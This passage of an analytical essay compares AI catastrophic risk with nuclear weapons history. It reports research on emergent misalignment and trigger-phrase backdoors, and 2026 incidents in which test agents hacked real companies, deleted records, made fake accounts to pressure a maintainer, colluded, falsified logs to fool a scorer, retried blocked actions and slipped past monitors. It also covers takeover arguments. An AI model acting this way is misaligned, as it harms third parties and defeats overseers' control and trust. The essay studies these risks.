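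People remember Bravo much better than these false alarms. They have also largely forgotten Castle Koon, a test the following month that yielded about 0.11 megatons instead of the expected 1. Nielsen uses the term "the Castle Bravo problem" for dangers in nature that people understand too late, and lists asbestos, leaded petrol, the pesticide DDT and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer as similar cases. The list, like the choice of the bomb as a precedent for AI, favours cases that did harm, so it cannot show how often surprises are bad.

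There is still reason to expect the known worst case to rise, because it depends on the most destructive effect established so far. A newly discovered effect raises it if it is worse than those already known, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In the 1970s a well-informed official might have put the toll of a full nuclear war in the hundreds of millions. If the famine models are even roughly right, the true figure was several times higher, and the worst case that people could demonstrate at the time was only a lower bound. The additional deaths would have come from an indirect effect, the loss of food in countries far from the fighting.

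This holds only for effects supported by good evidence. Anyone who had counted every fear in 1942 would have included the ignition of the atmosphere, which would have killed everyone on Earth, so later discoveries could only have lowered their estimated death toll. A forecaster should leave some room for unknown effects, but nuclear history provides no formula for how much.

### Surprises from trained AI models

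AI developers also discover some effects only after they have built a system. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as they intended. But it also gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers to those questions.

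When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the broader change did not appear. The code was the same, so the apparent intention behind it must have mattered. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular phrase. That model gave hostile answers mostly when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase could easily have judged the model safe.

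In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found another unexpected way for a model to acquire a trait. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained a second copy of the same original model on those lists, it named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. A tendency to give harmful answers could pass between models in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different originals. Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, so the researchers, like the chemists who found ozone loss, had identified a side effect of a process already in use.

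These cases partly resemble the nuclear ones, because researchers built the systems and chose the training data without knowing what the training would do. But they found both effects in the laboratory, with experiments that other people could repeat cheaply. OpenAI researchers later reported that a few hundred good examples were enough to reverse emergent misalignment in a model. Nobody can study a nuclear winter through repeated experiments or reverse one so easily. However, the physics of soot does not change, while developers release new AI models every few months, and a safety result for one model may not hold for the next.

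AI has had false alarms too. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive text on a large scale. OpenAI released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

### Nuclear winter as a model for AI risk

Stanford researchers Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue in *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, February 2024) that AI's threat to global systems resembles the uncertain, spreading effects of a nuclear winter. They think people are wrong to compare it to the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack. They point to disinformation, political polarisation and fake media that weaken democracy. They also warn that treating AI as an all-or-nothing threat could encourage the kind of thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

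The comparison is useful because most of the deaths in a nuclear winter would come from the failure of the food system. Someone who looked only for ways an AI system could kill people directly might similarly miss the largest danger. But nuclear winter is a poor example of a gradual harm, because it would begin within weeks of a war and could kill far more people than the explosions. The problems that Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack describe build up over years, more like the harm from leaded petrol. Climate scientists can also measure how soot absorbs light and how wheat responds to cold, but nobody has traced a comparable path from online disinformation to billions of deaths.

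AI also differs from nuclear weapons in how often people use it. More than a billion people now use AI, so common problems show up quickly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The company's tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. Users noticed within days, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

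Wide use can also expose rare problems, if someone recognises them. If a model does something dangerous once in 10 million conversations, a developer who tests it on 100,000 has about a 1% chance of seeing it. With a billion conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times a day, but the cases could look like unrelated mistakes, and many users would not report them.

Daily use reveals even less about how a model would behave in conditions that have not yet occurred. A model might act differently if it controlled a country's power grid or advised commanders during a war, and ordinary conversations would give little evidence of this, however many there were. Scientists had the same difficulty with nuclear winter, because the nuclear powers' hundreds of atmospheric tests did not reproduce the effects of a hundred cities burning.

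## Deliberately used weapons and autonomous agents

A nuclear warhead does nothing until people, or the warning and launch systems they built, set it off. Even the Soviet Perimeter system, which could help launch a retaliatory strike if an attack had killed the country's leaders, followed a plan that people had fixed in advance. If launches are unlikely in any one year, the yearly risk from an arsenal is roughly

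expected deaths = (P(deliberate launch) + P(launch by mistake)) × deaths if launched

Halving the probabilities of a deliberate nuclear attack and of one ordered because of a false alarm halves the expected deaths, even if no warheads are dismantled. That is why so much nuclear policy concerns the people who could order an attack and the false alarms that could mislead them.

An *autonomous agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. People build it and tell it what to do, but it makes many of the later decisions itself, so a disaster could begin with a request that nobody meant to be harmful.

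### Three routes to an AI catastrophe

Someone could misuse an AI system deliberately, a system could cause an accident while doing an assigned task, or people could lose control of a system that pursues its own course. Each route is a chain of events, only some of which have a counterpart in nuclear war.

| Route | Link | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Someone decides to do harm | Yes: a leader orders an attack |
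| | An AI system helps instead of refusing | Partly: launch crews could disobey |
| | The weapon or attack works | Yes |
| Accident | Someone gives a system a legitimate task | No: warheads have no everyday work |
| | The system chooses a harmful step | No |
| | Nobody stops it in time | Yes: officers must catch a false alarm |
| Loss of control | Training leaves a system with a goal nobody chose | No |
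| | The system gains access and avoids correction | No |
| | Its actions kill people on a large scale | Only in the result |

Misuse of AI is closest to the nuclear case because in both, a person intends the harm. Nielsen gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Its leaders predicted an apocalypse and then tried to cause one with sarin and biological weapons. They killed dozens of people, far fewer than they hoped. Nielsen worries that very capable AI would give similar groups the competence Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

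The probability of a chain of events is the product of the probabilities of its links, each given the ones before it, so one very unlikely link protects against everything that follows. In nuclear war, that link has been the decision to launch. Accidents and loss of control do not require anyone to decide to do harm, so protection against them has to come from other links being unlikely.

### How agency changes the tail

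Deterrence works on leaders who expect to lose their cities or their lives if they attack, and the taboo against nuclear weapons works on those who would be ashamed to use them or would fear condemnation. It is not obvious how either would restrain an AI system. If a system did respond to the threat of being shut down, the threat might give it a reason to hide what it was doing.

Launch procedures carry over better. They require codes and the cooperation of others, so that one person can't fire a missile alone. Developers can similarly limit which computers an agent can reach, and make it ask for approval before it takes certain actions. But unlike a missile, an agent that is blocked may try another route. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested how a safeguard that blocks dangerous actions would have affected earlier break-ins by those models. One of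 them, Claude Mythos 5, often responded to a block by trying something similar. Its attempts were simple, and Anthropic thinks the safeguard would have stopped it, but a more capable model might make more effective attempts.

Copies of one model can also fail together. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of doing something harmful in an unusual situation. If they fail independently, 10 will fail on average, and the chance that 30 or more do is less than one in a million. If they are copies that all react in the same way, the average is still 10, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail. Nuclear forces have a version of this problem, since one order can launch hundreds of missiles, but a person still has to give that order.

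Real copies fall between these extremes, because models choose their words partly at random and work in different circumstances. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them made contact with each other, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, and they were looking for a way to cheat. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. The case shows that it can be badly wrong to treat a thousand agents as a thousand independent risks. But these agents failed together partly because they could communicate, so we can't infer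 from this case how often isolated copies would fail in the same way.

Agency also allows some safeguards that no warhead has. Developers can train an agent to behave differently, test it in thousands of situations and correct it when it fails. In one set of simulated tasks, Mythos 5 tried to break out of its test environment in 59% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, never did. An agent may also refuse an order, which could stop a would-be mass murderer at the second link of the misuse chain. But refusal is only useful if it is selective, so developers have to train the agent to refuse to help make a pathogen but accept being switched off.

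### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

Several AI companies learned in 2026 that their agents had attacked real organisations during tests. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, found a fourth in August and published a long assessment in September.

The four incidents involved seven test runs of 10 to 34 hours each. A tester gave a model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. The instructions said that the model had no internet access and did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack, but a configuration error had left the internet open. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products, as is normal in such tests.

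Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that a company was real, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. The model attacked the company, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. The model stopped its attack when it realised its mistake. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, failed, and then broke into other organisations' systems.

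In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It revised this view after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might harm someone, but it behaved much as before. It stopped only when they gave it unambiguous proof. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence without the preceding hours of work were much more likely to recognise a real system. The research model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

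Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had recklessly pursued their tasks even when this could cause harm. It found no attempt to conceal anything, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic was assessing its own products, although it published the full Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an independent investigation.

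Google and Meta had similar incidents with the same testing company, Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May using basic methods, and stopped once it recognised that they were real. The fictional target again shared its name with a real company. Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a security flaw at another company (*Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing*, ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). Irregular called the cause "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and said the incident involved no escape from a closed environment. Anthropic, Google and Meta therefore had the same kind of accident partly because they relied on one supplier, which is also a common failure, though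 a human one.

The finding of no concealment covers only Anthropic's four cases. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, discovered that Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into other people's software during the institute's own tests. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access. The model created fake accounts to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting the code, although AISI (2026) reports that no harm resulted. It acted outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

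*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. This makes it harder to explain the attacks as confusion about what was real.

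### Why the incidents do not measure catastrophic risk

In each of these cases people asked for a cyberattack, but the models chose the real victims themselves, during tasks that they had hours to pursue. That choice is the middle link of the accident chain, and no warhead has ever made one like it. The evidence for the loss-of-control chain is weaker. In Anthropic's cases the models pursued only the flag they had been told to find. OpenAI's agents did look for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, but the agents' written reasoning was about fooling an automated scorer rather than people.

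The incidents do not give a useful failure rate either. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe as these seven runs, which is about one in 69 million, but in a huge number of those transcripts the model had no internet access or no reason to attack anything. AISI's nine runs out of 43 are about one in five, but they come from a test that asked a model to hack, with its safeguards off. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning in July that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison.

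Even a reliable rate of break-ins would not give us the probability of mass deaths. Nobody has shown that we can extrapolate from the frequency of data theft to that of human extinction, as we may be able to from small wars to large ones. To kill large numbers of people, an agent would also need dangerous means and enough time to use them before anyone intervened. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. METR reviewed only the part of the report about AI doing AI research, but its judgement shows that someone can take the incidents seriously and still think the current danger of catastrophe is small.

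The incidents are better evidence about the reliability of safety tests, which can be flawed, as the Los Alamos calculations could have been. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. One of its monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 incident and would probably have missed it. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning, the figure rose to about 50%. The model's repeated statements that nothing was real had misled the monitor as well. Anyone who relies on such tests to rule out a catastrophe should therefore allow for a larger chance that the tests are wrong.

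Staff at the companies worry more about unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described models far more powerful than the public ones that were difficult or perhaps impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed the models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

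These people may know things that outsiders do not, but they are anonymous, and the article gives no test results to show how serious the failures were. The article is good evidence that informed people are worried, but weak evidence for any particular probability. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unlike a warhead stored in a bunker, a model that a company keeps to itself will probably be in use, on the company's own research and computers. One of the models behind the Hugging Face attack was internal.

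### Agents, tools and power

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the strongest case that agency makes AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI system until its behaviour scores well in training, but they do not specify its goals, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. A system far more capable than people might then pursue something its makers never wanted. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so such a system would have reason to take control, and to behave well until it could. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one. A government can build a nuclear weapon and never use it, whereas on Yudkowsky and Soares's account, building a superintelligence with anything like today's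 methods is enough to cause the catastrophe.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, is less certain of disaster. Nielsen quotes him putting the probability of catastrophe at around 20%. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues argue that the danger comes from combining great intelligence with agency, and that developers could leave out the agency. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. It might also check actions that other systems propose. But companies are selling agents because customers want work done, and someone could build an agent around a system that only answers questions.

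The events of 2026 support part of this case. Training produced behaviour that nobody wanted, and the developers did not find it in time. But the models stuck to their assigned tasks, and some of them stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a system too weak to take over has no reason to try, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how a stronger one would behave. That may be right, but then experiments on today's models can do little to refute them. The improvement in newer models is just as hard to interpret. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

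Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a system's capability does not by itself give it power. A system can run a power grid only if someone connects it to the grid, and organisations have good commercial reasons to test it on less important work first. They can also restrict its permissions, monitor it and arrange for it to shut down when something goes wrong. On this view the greater danger is what people do with AI, and the model is often the wrong place to prevent it. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so spam filters and banks have to provide much of the defence.

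The break-ins also give this view some support. Anthropic thinks they would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated from the internet, which is an ordinary engineering failure with an ordinary remedy. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on organisations being careful, and some of the world's best-resourced AI companies were not careful enough. Commercial incentives can also work against control. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic compared two versions, one of which had practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it for giving up honestly. Employees found the other much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

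Much of the dispute over whether AI is a "tool" or an "agent" becomes clearer if one asks who sets the goal, who chooses the steps and whether people can still intervene. With a nuclear weapon, people set the goal, choose the steps and can intervene until the missile is launched. In the 2026 incidents, people set the goal and could have ended the run, but the model chose the steps. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep the ability to intervene, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to lose it. For tail risk, that ability matters more than who chooses the steps, because an accident that people can interrupt is much less likely to grow into a catastrophe.

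Nielsen thinks both sides pay too much attention to control. He sees the fundamental danger as the power that superintelligent AI would give to whoever used it, whether or not it went "rogue". Developers can train a model to withhold dangerous knowledge, but people disagree about what it should withhold, and armed forces in particular are unlikely to accept such limits, so someone will build systems without them. Nielsen argues that many people wrongly dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. He also thinks much of the work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, speeds up progress towards dangerous capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them.

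If every AI system were perfectly obedient, the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would disappear, but a cult like Aum Shinrikyo would have an obedient assistant. Nielsen's argument is therefore the hardest of the three to answer by pointing out that AI systems have no desires of their own. It is also the closest to the nuclear precedent, because a human still decides to use the weapon. But it depends on the unproven assumption that there are cheap, catastrophic technologies left to discover. His criticism of alignment research seems too strong when applied to accidents, where better training appears to help. In Anthropic's tests, a version of Mythos 5 trained with more of the exercises that the released model lacked showed less of the biased reasoning behind the PyPI incident.

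These arguments mostly concern different chains, and the risks add up. Someone who rejects the idea of a rogue AI can remove that chain's share of the total, but still has to estimate the risk of misuse and accidents.

### Deterring the states that build AI

Deterrence could restrain governments that want to build a powerful AI system, even if it might not restrain the system itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of this called "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state seemed close to building an AI system that would let it dominate the others, or that it might lose control of, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Because each state would expect this, none would gain much by racing for a monopoly. Mutual assured destruction threatens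 retaliation after an attack, whereas here the rivals must act before a project succeeds. They would need to know how far it had progressed and roughly agree on what was too far, but satellites may not be able to detect a crucial advance in software. A government that feared sabotage might hide its work or hurry to finish, and an attack on a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. The threat is also meant to deter deliberate bids for dominance, and would do less to prevent accidents. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test, which no foreign government would have had much reason to sabotage.

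## State monopoly and wide diffusion

A government can threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project only if it knows who the rival is and where to find the project. Governments have mostly known this about nuclear weapons. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and 81 years after Hiroshima nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. AI models spread faster and reach far more people, including many no government monitors. This *diffusion*, the spread of a technology to more holders and more uses, is another reason to doubt the analogy between AI and the bomb.

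### Why only nine countries have the bomb

In March 1963, when four countries had tested nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. China tested a bomb the following year. Since then, only four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons and kept them. South Africa secretly built six bombs and later dismantled them. Kennedy wanted a treaty to limit nuclear tests, and his warning described what might happen if governments did nothing. Governments later did much to limit the spread, so today's small number of nuclear states does not show that he was wrong to worry.

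Their job was easier because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and nobody can simply dig up either. Both are *excludable inputs*, necessary ingredients that their holders can keep from others. Judging by the Manhattan Project's spending, much of the difficulty lay in making them. By Ord's figures, Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced the uranium-235 and plutonium, took 80% of the money, compared with 4% for Los Alamos, which designed the bombs. Any country that copied the project after the war had to hide similar plants from spy planes and, later, satellites.

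The United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore by the end of the Second World War, but they could not monopolise uranium for long because low-grade ore is so common. Few countries, however, could turn ore into bomb material.

Governments added rules to these physical obstacles. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors can account for plutonium by weight, and a few missing kilograms could be enough for a bomb. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) adds that people notice when reactors, centrifuges and nuclear scientists cross borders. Inspectors also know which activities to watch, because a country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from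 spent fuel. The paper therefore draws a clear line between civil and military programmes, but it is blurrier than that, as France extracts plutonium to make fuel for its power stations.

These barriers have weakened over time. Wartime engineers could not get centrifuges to enrich uranium, but small American and Soviet teams succeeded after the war. Ord estimates that their centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as other methods, which allows a much smaller plant. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, credit the non-proliferation system with holding the number of nuclear states to nine, but warn that AI could help governments get better at hiding weapons programmes faster than inspectors get better at finding them. They base this warning on simulations rather than real cases.

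### Stolen designs and missing uranium

Knowledge of how to build a bomb spread much more easily than the material for one. Soviet intelligence had a summary of the British MAUD report by September 1941, about as early as American scientists did. In March 1943 it learned that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb, and by October 1945 Klaus Fuchs had supplied a detailed description of the bomb. One Soviet estimate put the total intelligence gathered at 10,000 typewritten pages. Ord reports the common view that this espionage saved the Soviet programme one to two years.

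The spies could not supply uranium, and in 1943 the Soviet Union had only a couple of tonnes of it, while a graphite reactor needs about 50. The Soviets officially asked their American allies for a kilogram of purified uranium, and the Americans deliberately sent an impure sample. Uranium that the Soviets found in defeated Germany brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year. Even with Fuchs's description, the Soviets needed almost four more years to test a bomb.

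The United States gave some knowledge away itself. In August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that left out key details, such as how to make plutonium implode. The first edition accidentally included a sentence about a problem that can stop a reactor from working. The government cut the sentence from the second edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two realised it mattered.

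Ord concludes that even an AI developer with security as tight as Los Alamos's should expect its key ideas to leak within two months to two years. One objection is that only the Soviets spied so successfully, and they had help from communist sympathisers abroad, who may have no equivalent today. Ord takes this seriously but still guesses that spying will remain very effective.

A thief could gain even more from an AI company than the Soviets gained from Los Alamos. A trained model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called *weights*, that determine how it responds. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Soviet engineers still had to build the bomb that Fuchs's documents described, whereas someone who stole a model's weights would have the finished product and need only the computers to run it.

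### Chips, algorithms, data and weights

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as they can plutonium or enriched uranium. They describe the nuclear system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. Whether anyone has such control over AI depends on which input one considers.

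| AI input | Can its holders keep it from others? | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Partly | Enrichment plants and reactors |
| Algorithms | Not for long | Bomb designs |
| Training data | Only the private part | None |
| Trained weights | Only until someone steals or releases them | A finished bomb that anyone could copy |

Chips are the best candidate for an AI equivalent of fissile material. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced ones and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, while the American company Nvidia dominates their design. Klyman and Piliero point out that an advanced model requires such chips, just as a bomb requires fissile material, and think governments could use this to limit who builds the most powerful systems. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's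 AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Horowitz and Kahn accept that the supply chain is concentrated but expect this to be temporary, because export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop substitutes. Better algorithms can also get more out of the same chips, and some chips evade the controls. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. The congressional investigation continues, and *Nvidia CEO faces fresh questions over chip diversion ahead of Senate testimony* (Sinkewicz 2026) reports new subpoenas from the Justice Department.

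American lawmakers also worry that Chinese companies use restricted chips remotely, without importing them, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem, because plutonium can't be used remotely.

Still, chips do seem to be a partial barrier. A country that smuggles in enough plutonium for one bomb becomes a nuclear power, but a company that smuggles in a few thousand chips barely narrows a sevenfold national gap in computing power. Chip supply also limits how many copies of a stolen model can run, but it does little to keep a small group from running a single copy of a model that someone else has trained.

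The other ingredients spread more easily. Researchers publish algorithms and take ideas with them when they change jobs. Much of the text that models learn from is public, and developers can train a new model on the answers of a better one. In a report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the Republican chairs of two congressional committees accuse major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect such answers from American models on a large scale, and attribute much of China's apparent progress to this. If they are right, followers who are short of chips may be unable to overtake the leaders but still able to stay close behind.

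### Months behind the leaders

Private companies, not governments, build nearly all the leading models. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. Some companies sell access to a model and keep its weights secret, while others release *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average delay of about four months across a range of abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer delay for cybersecurity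 alone. Raschka compared only models that the public can use, so open-weight models may be further behind the ones that companies keep to themselves.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, Britain seven years after, France 15 and China 19. Each also had to build or obtain its own reactors and plants. By contrast, when a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone with suitable computers can run it the same day.

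Many of those who do are ordinary businesses. The House committee chairs' report, published on 20 November, describes American companies adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. It gives the examples of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says they used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The chairs compare this to the spread of telecoms equipment from China's Huawei, which Congress later had to pay carriers to remove. They expect models to be harder to trace, because a company can download one, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from.

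The chairs want the United States to rely less on Chinese technology, and most of the uses they describe are harmless in themselves. But their evidence shows how little anyone knows about where these models are running. Nuclear inspectors could not do their job if they knew this little about where the world's plutonium was.

Gibbons quotes two experts who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to releasing a powerful, improvable technology to the public. The Smyth Report may have come closest, but its readers still needed a factory to build a bomb. Gibbons stresses that the harm from releasing a model comes later, when other people use it maliciously. Whoever releases it therefore can't know how much harm will follow, whereas a leader who orders a nuclear strike knows roughly what will happen.

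### How the number of holders changes the risk

Giving the same technology to more people leaves the worst case where it was but makes it more likely that someone will bring it about. Suppose n actors each have an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that none of them does is (1-p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is

1 - (1-p)^n

If each actor has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 0.9% a year with nine actors and 63% with a thousand. On these numbers, a world with a thousand actors would probably have a catastrophe within two years.

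Real actors are not equally dangerous. Among the nine nuclear states, the United States and Russia own more than four-fifths of the warheads. Suppose that only ten of the thousand actors can run the strongest AI systems, each with the same 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the other 990 have a chance of one in a million each. The chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 63% to 1.1%, nearly all of it from the ten. Adding more weak actors would then change the estimate much less than misjudging the risk from the strong ones.

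The actors' chances of causing a catastrophe also depend on facts they share. Nielsen worries about cheap recipes for mass destruction that AI could help people find. A given open-weight model can supply such a recipe either to everyone who downloads it or to no one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it can supply one, and that each actor would then have a 1% chance per year of using the recipe to cause a catastrophe. The average chance per actor is still 0.1%. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is still about 0.9% for nine actors, but for a thousand it is 10% instead of 63%, because there is a 90% chance that the model can't supply a recipe. If it can, about ten of the thousand would use the recipe in the first year.

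| Assumptions (average chance 0.1% per actor unless stated) | 9 actors | 1,000 actors |
|---|---|---|
| All equal and independent | 0.9% | 63% |
| At most ten strong actors; one in a million for each of the rest | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| 10% chance that a recipe exists; 1% per actor if it does | 0.9% | 10% |
| All equal and independent, with defences that cut each chance tenfold | 0.09% | 9.5% |

With only a few holders, the total is close to n × p and the first three rows agree. With a thousand, the assumptions matter more than the average, and they matter even more over time. After ten years, a thousand independent actors would make a catastrophe almost certain, but if the catastrophe depends on whether one recipe exists, the chance would still be about 10%.

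None of these numbers are measurements. Ten actors is probably too few for older AI models, since the House committee chairs say that anyone with a few thousand dollars of computing power can strip the safeguards from one prominent open-weight model. Most people who could do this don't want to kill anyone, though, and those who do would still need materials and laboratory skill to make a biological weapon. Horowitz and Kahn note that it is still uncertain whether AI gives unskilled people the knowledge they would need. However, a small group that expects to stay anonymous is harder to deter than a state.

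Defenders gain the same tools, so p need not stay fixed as n grows. The clearest evidence so far comes from cybersecurity, and it is mixed. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave an open-weight model security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model identified the flaws being fixed and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Publishing a fix before users receive it can therefore help attackers.

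There was also a wave of disclosures of serious software flaws in October 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw this as the point when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but also took reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system was working, since more people were finding and repairing flaws. The House committee chairs cite a more worrying case, in which an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest financial institutions, reportedly with an AI tool built on an open Chinese model.

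Breaking into a bank's computers is very different from causing mass deaths, and it is unclear how well lessons from software apply to other threats. A company can patch millions of computers within days, but nobody can immunize people against a new pathogen that quickly, so attackers who use one might keep their advantage for much longer.

### Few holders at the frontier, many behind it

The most powerful unreleased models resemble a nuclear monopoly. Only a few companies can train them, in large data centres full of scarce chips, and outsiders depend heavily on what those companies disclose. If people lost control of such a model, the disaster would start at one of these companies, so the care each one takes matters more than the number of people who use AI.

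Gibbons compares the heads of these companies to the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, to warn against giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first. Some nuclear-armed countries already require more than one person to agree to a launch, and a government could likewise require more than one person to agree before a company releases a model.

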